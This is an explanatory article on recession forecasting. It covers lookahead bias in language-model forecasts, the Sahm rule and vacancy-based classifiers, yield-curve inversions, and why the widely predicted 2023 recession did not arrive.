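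Another approach is to have a language model read news or official documents and turn them into a predictor. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) gave a small model *Wall Street Journal* articles and had it classify whether each one pointed to a rise, a fall or neither in 14 economic quantities. It then compared the average classifications with surveys of forecasters and investors. For 13 of the 14 quantities, the correlations broadly matched those in an earlier study. This suggests that the model reads the news much as forecasters do, but forecasters miss most recessions, so agreeing with them is not evidence of accuracy.

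The third and simplest way is to give the model some statistics and ask for a forecast.

### A model that has read about 2008

The obvious test of any of these methods is how it would have done in 2008. Researchers can test an ordinary statistical model this way by estimating its coefficients only on data up to 2007. But a language model's training text includes years of articles, books and papers about the crisis, so if it forecasts a deep recession from the figures of early 2008, it may be drawing on that text rather than on the figures. It may also be using revised figures that weren't available at the time, since Crane and colleagues found that models prompted to recall past GDP growth return a mixture of early and revised estimates.

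Researchers often try to solve this by telling the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models follow this instruction. They gave a model the interest rate, growth and inflation for a real date, such as May 2005, and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. They then repeated the prompt, changing only the stated date of the figures to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times.

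They did this for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each date, using Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, three of the leading open-weight models of 2025. All three failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–09 crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three forecast lower growth under the real date than under the fake one, mostly because they treated the real date as the start of a recession.

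A forecaster in November 2008 would also have known part of this, since Lehman Brothers had collapsed two months earlier. Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few explicit references to later events in the answers they read. For example, a Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 cited the sharp decline in oil prices in the second half of the year, though prices had only just begun to fall. Later events in a model's training data can also influence its forecast without appearing in the answer.

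Eliseev and Seleznev found that the models were somewhat sensitive to dates even when they had nothing to remember, but this effect was usually too small to explain the gaps. They also note that four earlier papers on forecasting with language models, including one by Hansen and colleagues, measured accuracy on periods covered by the models' training. Those accuracy figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how the models would do in the future.

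### How much do models remember?

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured memory more directly. They gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether GDP growth had been above or below 2 percent. For comparison, they used a family of small models with one version per year, each trained only on text from before the end of its year. They put each question to a version whose training text predated the answer.

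The area under the ROC curve was 0.48 for these time-limited models, about what guessing would give, and between 0.66 and 0.83 for seven ordinary models. Memory does not explain all of the ordinary models' performance. A small model trained on no text from after 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, apparently because its general tendencies about dates happened to match the outcomes. Still, six of the seven ordinary models did significantly better than the time-limited ones.

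Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether using the text of the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes improves estimates of current-quarter growth. They made 150 monthly forecasts from 2012 to 2024, each using only the data available at the time. The RMSE was 1.91 percentage points without the text, 1.96 with the time-limited language model, and 1.90 with the best of the ordinary ones. Predicting the average of past growth gave an RMSE of 1.89. The text did not significantly improve the estimates of the SPF, GDPNow or the New York Fed either.

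This is weak evidence against using text, because the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percent or more between readers. It is no evidence about recessions, because Arunkumar and colleagues left out the second and third quarters of 2020 and the test period contained no other recession.

### Waiting for the next recession

The cleanest solution is to test a model only on events after its training data end. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) supports this with a measure of remembered outcomes in forecasts about companies. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the measure is clearly positive in the years covered by training and drops to about zero in the year after.

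Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* They have language-model agents search the web and estimate economic indicators shortly before the official figures come out, so the agents cannot recall a published answer. They consider the agents promising as real-time estimators. But this is nowcasting, the task at which human forecasters already do best, and the results are little evidence of whether the agents can predict recessions a year away.

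Nobody can run the equivalent test for recessions yet, because the last one ended in April 2020. The time-limited models could be tested fairly on 2008, but they are tiny by current standards, so a poor result would be weak evidence about the best models. Since 1945 the United States has averaged about one recession every six years, so collecting nine new ones would take more than half a century. Eliseev and Seleznev note that the models at the top of one popular ranking are rarely more than two months old. A long record of dated forecasts would therefore have to come from whichever model was best at the time, much as the SPF's record comes from a panel whose members keep changing.

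## Can a recession be recognised once it has begun?

Economists have usually needed about three months after a peak to judge a recession more likely than not, and six months or more to be sure. Newer rules based on unemployment and job vacancies appear to detect recessions faster when tested on past data, but they wrongly signalled one in 2024.

### How quickly economists noticed after the war

In *The Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, Fels (1968) treated recognition as a gradual process in which a forecaster first sees that a turning point is possible, then that it is likely, and finally that it has happened. He collected what ten widely read business magazines, investment services and bank newsletters had published around the eight turning points between 1948 and 1961.

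Few of these publications gave odds, so Fels and his colleague Elton Hinshaw inferred them from the wording. Each scored every quotation from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning near-certainty, by how likely the writer seemed to consider a turning point within a month of the official date. Writers who gave no hint of a coming peak got 10, roughly the normal chance of a peak in any three months of an expansion. The table gives Fels's averages for the eight publications that covered every turning point.

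| Months from the turning point | Average score at peaks | Average score at troughs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 21 | 38 |
| Same month | 36 | 53 |
| 1 after | 40 | 61 |
| 2 after | 47 | 69 |
| 3 after | 51 | 81 |
| 4 after | 69 | 87 |
| 6 after | 86 | 97 |

These scores are rough. Fels admitted that his scores and Hinshaw's often differed widely, though he thought it fairly easy to tell which side of 50 a writer was on. The three-month delay at peaks matches what Zarnowitz and Moore later found in surveys. The *Wall Street Journal* panel also took three months in 2008, even though forecasters then had far more data than those of the 1950s.

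The publications recognised troughs about four months sooner than peaks. Fels's explanation is that forecasters generally expected each recession to be short and mild, and after the war they were right. Some of their apparent skill at recognising troughs therefore came from optimism. The publication with the highest scores at all four troughs ranked only fourth of the eight at peaks.

*The Recognition Pattern of the Federal Open Market Committee* (Hinshaw, 1968) applied the same method to the minutes of that committee (the FOMC), which sets the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. It counted a turning point as recognised once the score passed 50 and as confirmed once it reached 90. The policymakers did about as well as the average business publication. Their score was usually near 50 two months after a turning point, and they had confirmed six of the seven turning points within six months.

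The exception was the peak of November 1948. Policymakers had spent almost three years struggling to contain inflation, and in March 1949 they still regarded the decline as a "healthy readjustment". Hinshaw found that they did not accept the economy was in recession until June, seven months after the peak.

Policymakers sometimes acted before they were sure. After the peak of July 1953, they began actively easing credit in September, when Hinshaw scored them at 70, but did not confirm the recession until the following January. At troughs they tightened only once they were almost certain of a recovery. This makes sense if they thought a missed recession would do more harm than a few months of unnecessarily easy credit. They also came close to two false alarms, in 1951–52 and 1956, though in the first their score never rose above 40.

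### Nowcasts and the single bad quarter

Nowcasts estimate each part of the current quarter's GDP from monthly reports, such as retail sales for consumer spending and building figures for construction. A model such as GDPNow extrapolates the missing months, weights each part's growth by its share of GDP and adds the results. If consumer spending makes up 68 percent of GDP and is growing at a 2 percent rate, it contributes about 1.4 percentage points to GDP growth. The estimate usually improves as more reports replace extrapolations.

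Even a perfect nowcast of GDP would not show whether the economy was in recession, because GDP can fall for a quarter without a broad or lasting decline. According to figures in Hinshaw's study, real GNP fell in both the first and third quarters of 1956, but the expansion did not peak until 1957.

Imports are a common reason for a misleading quarterly GDP figure. Statisticians subtract them from GDP because spending and inventory figures already include foreign goods. An import surge should therefore leave GDP unchanged, but the inventory figures may not include all the goods immediately. Suppose purchases by households, firms and government add 2 points to growth, a surge of imports subtracts 4, and the measured rise in inventories adds back only 1.5. GDP then appears to fall by 0.5 percent, even though demand is growing.

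Something like this happened in early 2025, when American firms rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect. Official figures showed that GDP fell in the first quarter, and NerdWallet reports that growth rebounded strongly in the second and third. By November 2026, according to Brown's chart, revisions had turned the first-quarter fall into a rise of 0.1 percent. Trade and inventories had also pulled GDP down in early 2022, while employers were still hiring rapidly. In both cases, a forecaster who correctly nowcast the reported fall in GDP and announced a recession would have been wrong.

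### Models with two regimes

In 1989 James Hamilton proposed a model that estimates the probability of recession. It assumes that the economy is always in one of two regimes, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate. Nobody observes the regime, so the model infers it from the growth figures, using the fact that both regimes tend to persist.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Monthly activity grows by 0.3 percent on average in expansions and shrinks by 0.3 percent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in both. An expansion has a 2 percent chance of ending each month, and a recession has a 90 percent chance of continuing. If last month's probability of recession was P, the probability before any new data is:

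0.90 × P + 0.02 × (1 − P)

The new figure then changes the odds according to how much more likely it would be in a recession than in an expansion:

new odds of recession = old odds × (likelihood in a recession / likelihood in an expansion)

A monthly fall of 0.3 percent is about three times as likely in a recession, so it triples the odds. If the probability of recession starts at 2 percent and activity falls by 0.3 percent every month, it rises like this:

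| Months of decline | Probability of recession |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 87% |

The model takes three months to put the probability of recession at 50 percent, about as long as Fels's publications took. A steeper fall in activity would be much quicker to recognise. If activity fell by 1.5 percent in the first month, the probability would jump from 2 to 92 percent at once.

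Users also need a threshold for declaring a recession. Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger applied a two-regime model to four monthly series and declared a recession only after the probability had been above 80 percent for three months in a row. In the example, they would have had to wait until the seventh month of decline, plus the time it takes to publish the data. Chauvet and Hamilton built a similar model that uses only GDP, and Hamilton's published recession index comes from it.

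Both models were slow to detect the recession that followed the peak of December 2007. They signalled it in January 2009, 13 months after the peak and a month after the NBER's announcement, according to Hamilton's own review, which Michaillat (2026) cites in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*. The figures available during 2008 showed a much milder decline than the revised ones do, so there was little for the models to detect. A different rule, which the economist Edward Leamer based on employment, industrial production and unemployment, still showed no recession in August 2008.

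### The Sahm rule

Unemployment figures come out within about a week of the end of the month, and later revisions barely change them. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, used them in a proposal to send households money automatically when a recession begins. Her trigger was:

latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points

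The averaging smooths out monthly noise. The rule works because rises in unemployment tend to lead to further rises, as people who lose their jobs spend less and other firms then need fewer workers. Krugman points out in *Keep Sahm and carry on* that Sahm meant the rule to show that a recession was under way, not to predict one.

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in May 2024, 4.1 percent in June and 4.3 percent in July, an average of 4.13 percent. The lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months was 3.60 percent. The difference was 0.53 points, just enough to trigger the Sahm rule, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. Share prices fell sharply on the day the figures came out.

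The rule would have signalled a recession one month later if the unemployment rates had not been rounded. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, calculated that with unrounded rates the figure was 0.49 in July, just below the threshold, and 0.54 in August.

No recession followed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* noted at the time that GDP had grown at a rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter, and that Sahm herself did not believe the country was in recession, though she thought the risk had risen. It also warned that the rule rested on a pattern in a small sample, with no theoretical reason for the exact threshold. A threshold of 0.5 made the rule fit every recession since 1960, but Michaillat and Saez found that it failed on earlier data.

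### Why unemployment rose without a recession

One explanation for the false alarm is that more people were looking for work. According to the blog atpercent, the foreign-born labour force grew by about three million between early 2023 and mid-2025. Such growth can raise the unemployment rate because newcomers often take time to find jobs and count as unemployed until they do.

Suppose 160 million people have jobs and 6 million are looking for work, which makes the unemployment rate 3.6 percent. Then 2.5 million more people start looking, and 1.5 million of them find jobs. The unemployment rate rises to 4.15 percent, enough to trigger the Sahm rule, even though nobody has lost a job and 1.5 million more people are working.

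Layoff figures fit this account. New claims for unemployment insurance normally rise sharply in a recession, but they returned to their 2019 level in 2022 and stayed there, according to the Federal Reserve's *Assessing Recession Risks with State-Level Data* (2026).

But an increase in labour supply cannot be the whole explanation, because employers were also looking for fewer workers. Michaillat reports that vacancies per unemployed worker fell from about two in 2022 to one in 2024, and that industrial production shrank in parts of 2023 and 2024. Vacancies had been extraordinarily high after the pandemic, so employers could cut back considerably by leaving jobs unfilled before they had to dismiss anyone. On this account, the labour market was cooling from overheated to normal. The rule cannot distinguish such cooling from the start of a recession, because it measures only the change in unemployment.

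The rule has also given many false alarms abroad. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested it in 32 countries, using the threshold that worked best in each, which for Japan was only 0.1 points. The rule caught about two-thirds of recessions early, but 37 percent of its 154 signals came with no recession in the year before or after. These results overstate how well the rule would have worked in practice, because someone using it at the time would not have known each country's best threshold.

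### Adding job vacancies

Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez tried to make the rule faster and more reliable by adding job vacancies, which usually fall as unemployment rises at the start of a recession. They calculate the Sahm indicator and a matching one for vacancies, which is the fall in the three-month average vacancy rate from its highest level in the past 12 months. Their indicator is the smaller of the two:

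indicator = minimum (rise in unemployment rate, fall in vacancy rate)

The combined indicator can be high only if unemployment is rising and vacancies are falling. In June 2003, for example, the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 without a recession, but vacancies had fallen much less. Removing such false signals let Michaillat and Saez lower the threshold to 0.3 points, which sped up detection by more than waiting for both series delayed it.

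The table shows how many months after the start of each recession the two rules would have signalled it. The NBER counts the month after the peak as the first month of a recession.

| First month of recession | Sahm rule | Michaillat and Saez's rule |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | 4 | 2 |
| January 1970 | 1 | 0 |
| December 1973 | 6 | 2 |
| February 1980 | 0 | −1 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 2 |
| August 1990 | 2 | 0 |
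| April 2001 | 2 | −1 |
| January 2008 | 1 | 3 |
| March 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Users would have had to wait longer than this, because the data come out the following month and because Michaillat and Saez dated a signal one month earlier when the previous month's reading was closer to the threshold. In the published version, the average delays are 2.7 months for the Sahm rule and 1.2 months for theirs.

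They also added an upper threshold of 0.8 points, above which a recession has certainly started. Between the two thresholds, the probability rises in a straight line. The indicator was 0.54 in August 2024, so the probability of recession was:

(0.54 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 48 percent

Michaillat and Saez derived this probability by assuming that one true threshold separates recessions from other times and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. They did not estimate the probability from how often recessions followed similar readings, so it is not a probability in the same sense as a probit's. The 0.3 comes from the highest reading without a recession and the 0.8 from the lowest peak in a recession, so a single unusual episode can move either one.

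The rule also puts the probability of recession at zero whenever the indicator is below 0.3. Employ America, a policy research group, objected that the indicator usually crosses 0.3 after a recession has begun, so the rule must give a probability of zero in some recession months.

Adding vacancies should have protected the rule from a false alarm caused by labour supply, but it didn't in 2024 because vacancies were falling from their post-pandemic high while unemployment was rising.

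### Millions of rules with perfect records

Michaillat and Saez chose one way of smoothing and combining the two series. Michaillat (2025), in *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, used a computer to search through many others. The search varied how much to smooth the data, how far back to look for the low in unemployment and the high in vacancies, how to combine the two, and where to set the threshold. Each set of choices is a classifier, a rule that sorts months into recession and expansion.

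Michaillat kept only the classifiers that detected all 15 American recessions between 1929 and 2021 with no false alarms. More than two million passed. He then looked for those that no other classifier beat on both average delay and how much the delay varied from one recession to the next. Seven of these had delays consistent enough for him to use.

On data for May 2025, this group gave a 71 percent chance that the United States was in recession, which was the share of its classifiers that had signalled one (five of seven). Three had done so in late 2023 and two more in mid-2024, according to Michaillat's Econbrowser post, *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*. All seven used the same two series, so they were likely to be wrong together. A later version of the paper, *Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025),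 gave 64 percent on data for September.

The evidence since then suggests there was no recession. GDP growth slowed to 0.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but it was 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to BEA's late November estimate. Advisor Perspectives reports that payroll employment was near its all-time high in July 2026 and that real retail sales were at a record in June. The NBER's committee has not announced a peak. Since 1980 it has taken at most 12 months to announce one, and by December 2026 about three years had passed since the first of the classifiers signalled a recession. Michaillat now counts the episode as a false alarm.

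### What was the perfect fit worth?

A perfect record on 15 recessions is weaker evidence than it seems, even for a rule that nobody has tuned. If each of a rule's signals had an 82 percent chance of being right, the rule would still have about one chance in 20 of getting all 15 right. Michaillat also kept only the classifiers that had a perfect record, so some of them will have fitted the past partly by luck, as with machine-learning models that have many predictors.

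Michaillat tried to guard against this by training classifiers on early data and testing them on later years. Classifiers trained on data up to 1984 detected all four recessions from 1985 to 2021 with no false alarms, and then put the chance of recession in May 2025 at 83 percent. The test showed that the method could recognise new recessions. It was a weaker check on false alarms, because no slowdown between 1985 and 2021 looked as much like a recession, without being one, as the slowdown of 2023–24. In a 2026 paper, Michaillat calls that slowdown the most recession-like episode without a recession in half a century.

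Before the outcome was clear, Michaillat wrote that if there turned out to be no recession, he would retrain the algorithm and conclude that labour-market data were a less reliable guide than he had thought. The 2026 paper retrains it with a new search. Of 1,521 classifiers with perfect records up to 2021, only 1,028 still had one by the end of 2025, so one slowdown eliminated about a third of them. None of the classifiers that used unemployment alone had a perfect record.

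The new paper also changes how Michaillat chooses among the surviving classifiers. He repeatedly cuts off the data before a past episode, applies 34 selection methods to the earlier data, and checks which method would have done best on that episode. The next table shows how the whole procedure would have performed since 1978, using only earlier data to choose each classifier.

| Recession began | Probability first above zero | Probability reached 100% | NBER announcement |
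|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| None | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

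This is a much better guide to what a user could expect than the perfect fit. The procedure detected all six recessions, and its first warning came on average about five months before the NBER's announcement. But those first warnings could be faint, as in February 1980, when the probability of recession was only 7 percent. Reaching certainty took 4.8 months on average, and in July 2024 the procedure signalled a recession with certainty when there was none.

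The test is also not quite real-time. Michaillat knew the whole history when he designed the procedure, and the vacancy figures for 1951 to 2000 come from a series that another economist constructed in 2010. In 2008, the procedure was no faster than people. Its recession probability first rose above zero with the April data, while the *Wall Street Journal* panel's average had already passed 50 percent in March. However, the procedure's probability did not fall back over the summer, when the economists became less worried.

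People usually design rules for detecting recessions by choosing the classifiers that gave the earliest warnings on past data. Michaillat found that this method gave the worst results on later episodes. The single classifier with the earliest warnings would have signalled a recession for nearly all of 2023 and 2024. Choosing the classifier that had reached certainty soonest worked best.

The classifier now in use put the probability of recession at zero in August 2026. It also gives zero for 2023–24, but only because Michaillat retrained it on those years. Its indicator peaked at 0.47 points during that slowdown, and the retraining raised its lower threshold from 0.35 to 0.47. The upper threshold is 0.53, so a slowdown only slightly worse than the last one would raise the probability to 100% again.

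## Why did the recession forecast for 2023 not come?

For decades, economists had recognised recessions only once they had begun. In late 2022 they widely predicted one, but it did not come. Inflation had reached its highest rate in forty years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than at any time since the early 1980s. In October the *Wall Street Journal* panel put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 63 percent. On average, its members expected GDP to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023. A recession that year would have been "the most widely anticipated downturn on record", according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever*.

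Other forecasters differed mainly in how sure they were. A Bloomberg Economics model put the chance of a recession by October 2023 at 100 percent. In December, economists in a Bankrate survey put it at 64 percent (The Spokesman-Review). The Conference Board forecast a recession from about the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Forecasters at the National Association for Business Economics expected unemployment to rise from 3.7 to 4.5 percent by the end of 2023 (CFO Dive). The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected GDP to fall in the second half of that year.

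The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) was more cautious. It put the chance of a fall in GDP at 43.5 to 49.4 percent for each quarter of 2023, but its median growth forecast was above zero in all four.

| Forecaster | Forecast in late 2022 | Outcome, on revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| SPF panel | Growth of 0.7% in 2023, unemployment of 4.4% in the last quarter | 2.9% and 3.8% |
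| Livingston panel | GDP falling at a 1.0% rate in the second half of 2023 | GDP rose at a rate of about 4% |
| NABE panel | Unemployment of 4.5% in the last quarter of 2023 | 3.8% |
| Conference Board | A recession lasting until mid-2023 | GDP rose at a rate of more than 2% in both quarters |
| Bank of England | British GDP falling until mid-2024 | GDP rose slightly in 2023 |

The Bank of England projected the longest downturn, two years from the middle of 2022. It based this projection on financial markets' expectation that it would raise its interest rate to about 5.25 percent. The Bank doubted that it would need to raise the rate that far, and projected a much shorter recession if the rate stayed at 3 percent. British GDP fell only a little, in the last two quarters of 2023. A wrong assumption about interest rates cannot explain the Bank's error, because the rate did reach 5.25 percent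 in August 2023.

As 2023 went on, forecasters moved the expected recession later instead of dropping it from their forecasts. In March, after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, Fed staff forecast a mild recession for later in the year, a forecast they withdrew in July. In May the SPF panel put the chance of a fall in GDP at 38.8 percent for the current quarter and 45.2 percent for the next (EconomicGreenfield). By November the panel expected growth of 2.4 percent for 2023, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), but it also raised the odds of a fall in GDP in each of the next three quarters. The Conference Board did not withdraw its recession signal until February 2024.

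### The longest inversion

The yield spread also falsely signaled a recession. The ten-year Treasury yield fell below the three-month yield in October 2022 and stayed there until December 2024, which was 780 days by the count of whitehatnetizen (2026), a personal website. In July 2024 the blogger New Deal democrat (2024) noted in *The inverted Treasury yield curve* that the ten-year yield had also been below the two-year yield for more than two years. Neither spread had ever stayed negative for so long without a recession having already started.

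The ten-year yield fell furthest below the three-month yield in May 2023, when the gap was about 1.7 percentage points. The New York Fed's formula converts that to a 71 percent chance of recession in May 2024. When the ten-year yield rose back above the two-year yield in September 2024, some investors took that as a recession signal too, according to the research firm TrendMacro (2024).

*The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) shows how much this one episode weakened the term spread's statistical record. Chinn fitted a probit model using the spread and the short-term interest rate to data up to 2018, and treated a probability above 33 percent as a warning. The model signaled every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, but gave a false alarm for 2024. When Chinn refitted it to data up to August 2026, it missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 and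 still gave the false alarm.

The reason is probably that the inversion of 2022–24 was so deep and long. Fitting the probit to more than two years of inversion without a recession reduces the weight on the spread. With that smaller weight, the milder inversions before the three earlier recessions no longer raise the estimated probability of recession above 33 percent, but the much deeper inversion of 2022–24 still does.

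The leading index includes a yield spread, as Econbrowser pointed out in late 2024, so part of its decline came from the yield curve inversion. The index's false alarm is therefore not separate confirmation that something unusual happened.

### Why the economy kept growing

Most forecasters reasoned that higher interest rates would reduce spending, that firms would then lay people off, and that inflation would fall as a result. They were right about inflation. The SPF panel expected consumer prices to rise by 3.4 percent between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, and they rose by 3.2 percent. But the panel wrongly thought that inflation would fall this far only if the economy became much weaker.

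Recovering supply best explains why growth continued while inflation fell. Supply chains returned to normal after the pandemic, energy prices fell and more people joined the labour force, so firms could produce more without raising prices as fast. Extra demand alone could explain the growth, but it should have kept inflation high. Cheaper gas also helps explain why Britain did better than the Bank of England had projected.

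Supply doesn't explain why such high interest rates did so little harm to spending. A common explanation is that households had saved much more than usual in 2020 and 2021, when the government was sending them money and many shops and restaurants had closed. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated that these extra savings peaked at about $2.1 trillion and that households had spent them by early 2024. The savings probably supported spending in 2023, but the estimate depends heavily on how much saving counts as normal, and GDP grew by 2.8 percent in 2024, when the extra savings had supposedly run out.

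Government borrowing also supported demand. The federal deficit rose from about 5 percent of GDP in the 2022 fiscal year to about 6 percent in 2023, which is unusual when unemployment is low. Chief economists in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) rated fiscal support as the key source of resilience since 2020. But part of the 2023 increase came from lower tax revenue from investment gains after share prices fell in 2022, so the larger deficit probably raised spending by less than its size suggests.

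Fixed-rate debt is the explanation with the best statistical support. Most American mortgages have a rate fixed for 30 years, and many homeowners had refinanced at around 3 percent in 2020 and 2021, so the Fed's rate increases did not change their payments. Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara tested this idea with the debt service ratio, the share of income that households and firms spend on debt payments. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) summarises their results. The figures below are pseudo-R², which is higher when a probit model fits better.

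| Model for the United States | Fit |
|---|---|
| Yield spread, data before 2020 | 0.33 |
| Yield spread, all data | 0.26 |
| Yield spread and debt service ratio, all data | 0.57 |

The model no longer gives a false alarm for 2024 when it includes the ratio. The same is true when Chinn and Ferrara fit it only to data from before 2020, and that version still identifies the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. So the result does not depend on fitting the model to the period when the expected recession failed to arrive.

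The choice of the ratio may still reflect hindsight. When Chinn proposed it in 2024, New Deal democrat warned in *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?* (2024) against "just so" indicators that fit the past without making a testable prediction. The ratio is easier to defend than most such indicators, because Claudio Borio and colleagues had already found in 2020 that it helped to predict recessions.

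Evidence from other countries is mixed. Germany's spread implied a 70 percent chance of recession, and adding the debt service ratio removes that warning too, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). But the warning may have been correct. An International Monetary Fund working paper describes a "pronounced recession" in Germany in 2023–24, although neither ECRI nor the German Council of Economic Experts has declared one.

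The fixed-rate explanation is harder to apply to Canada, where mortgages usually reset within about five years and borrowers were much more exposed to higher rates. In Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), the model with the debt service ratio still predicts a Canadian recession for 2024, but none came. Low debt payments may well have helped the United States avoid a recession, but Canada seems to have avoided one without them.

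### An inversion about inflation?

The last explanation is that the yield curve inverted because investors expected inflation to fall, and that they never expected a recession. The SPF panel expected inflation to drop from 7.7 percent over 2022 to 2.5 percent over 2024. An investor who agreed could expect the Fed to cut rates simply because inflation had fallen.

If that is right, a model that accounts for the slowdown people expected should give a lower probability of recession. When Chinn and Ferrara added the expected change in unemployment to their model and replaced the three-month yield with the Fed's own interest rate, the probability for 2024 fell below their 40 percent threshold. But the new model fit the data barely better than one using the spread alone, and it missed the 2007–09 recession. Removing the term premium, the extra return on long bonds, made no appreciable difference.

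This is only weak support. The Chicago Fed broke down the near-term spread and found that expected falls in inflation had also tended to come before recessions, so forecasters had little reason to treat the one in 2022 as harmless.

### Was a 63 percent forecast wrong?

The *Wall Street Journal* panel put the chance of recession at 63 percent, which left a 37 percent chance of no recession. The absence of a recession therefore doesn't prove the panel wrong, though it does refute the model that put the chance at 100 percent.

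The SPF panel's probabilities of a fall in GDP scored badly for the four quarters of 2023, with a Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.020 for a constant forecast of 14 percent, roughly the historical share of quarters in which GDP fell. But the four quarters were not separate tests, because falls in GDP tend to come together. If the quarters had been independent, the panel's probabilities would have implied only an 8 percent chance that GDP would rise in all four. Without that assumption, the same probabilities are consistent with a chance as high as 51 percent.

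Bayes' rule shows how far one non-event should change our minds. Suppose we think it equally likely that the *Journal* panel's odds are right and that they are twice as high as they should be. If they are right, the chance of no recession after October 2022 was 37 percent. If the true risk was half as large, the chance was 68.5 percent. Then:

probability that the odds are right = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.685) = 35 percent

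That is a noticeable fall from 50 percent, but far from enough to refute the panel's odds. Someone who was 80 percent sure of those odds at first would still be 68 percent sure.

The failed 2023 forecast should reduce confidence in the yield curve even less. Of the nine main inversions from 1966 to 2019, eight came before a recession. If we start with no opinion about how reliable inversions are, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a recession follows the next one at (8 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 82 percent. The failure of 2022–24 lowers this to 9/12, or 75 percent. Two more failures in a row would lower it to 64 percent.

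### The scares of 2025 and 2026

Recession odds fell through 2024, then jumped in April 2025 after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. The *Journal* panel's average rose from 22 percent in January to 45 percent in April. It fell to 33 percent by October and 27 percent in January 2026, according to Econbrowser's *WSJ Economic Survey*. Only two of the 74 economists in the January 2026 survey predicted two or more consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

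The economy did weaken in 2025. Employers added an average of 49,000 jobs a month, down from 168,000 in 2024, and unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.4 percent over the year (EconomicGreenfield's *The January 2026 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2026)). A forecaster who put the chance of a recession at 45 percent in April was therefore right that the risk had risen, but still thought a recession less likely than not.

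War in Iran then disrupted oil supplies. A special *Journal* survey in March 2026 put the chance of recession at 32 percent (GlobeSt, *Economists see one in three chance of recession over next year*, 2026). April's average was 33 percent, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 85 percent (EconomicGreenfield, *The April 2026 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey*, 2026). By July the average had fallen to 25 percent, its lowest since early 2025, according to Financial News (2026).

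The SPF panel's estimated chance of a fall in GDP moved in the same direction. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) put it at 17.9 percent for the current quarter and 25.1 percent for the third. Three months later, the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) lowered the third-quarter figure to 13.3 percent. GDP grew that quarter, at a rate of 3.4 percent on BEA's first estimate and 4.3 percent on its second, so the panel was again better at judging the current quarter than the next one.

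### What forecasters fear now

By the end of 2026 hardly anyone expected a recession soon. The November SPF panel saw a low probability of falling GDP (Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*). The New York Fed's yield-curve model put the chance of recession in October 2027 at 12.4 percent, and the Sahm rule's indicator stood at zero (Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*). Large banks expected growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027 (凤凰网 (2026), in *华尔街集体预警*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report).

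In a December survey for the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School, economists' most common answer was that the next recession would begin in 2029 or later. They named a collapse in spending on artificial intelligence as its most likely cause (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). In July, bank economists in SIFMA's *US Economic Survey* (2026) had also listed an AI correction among the main risks, along with wider conflict and higher energy prices.

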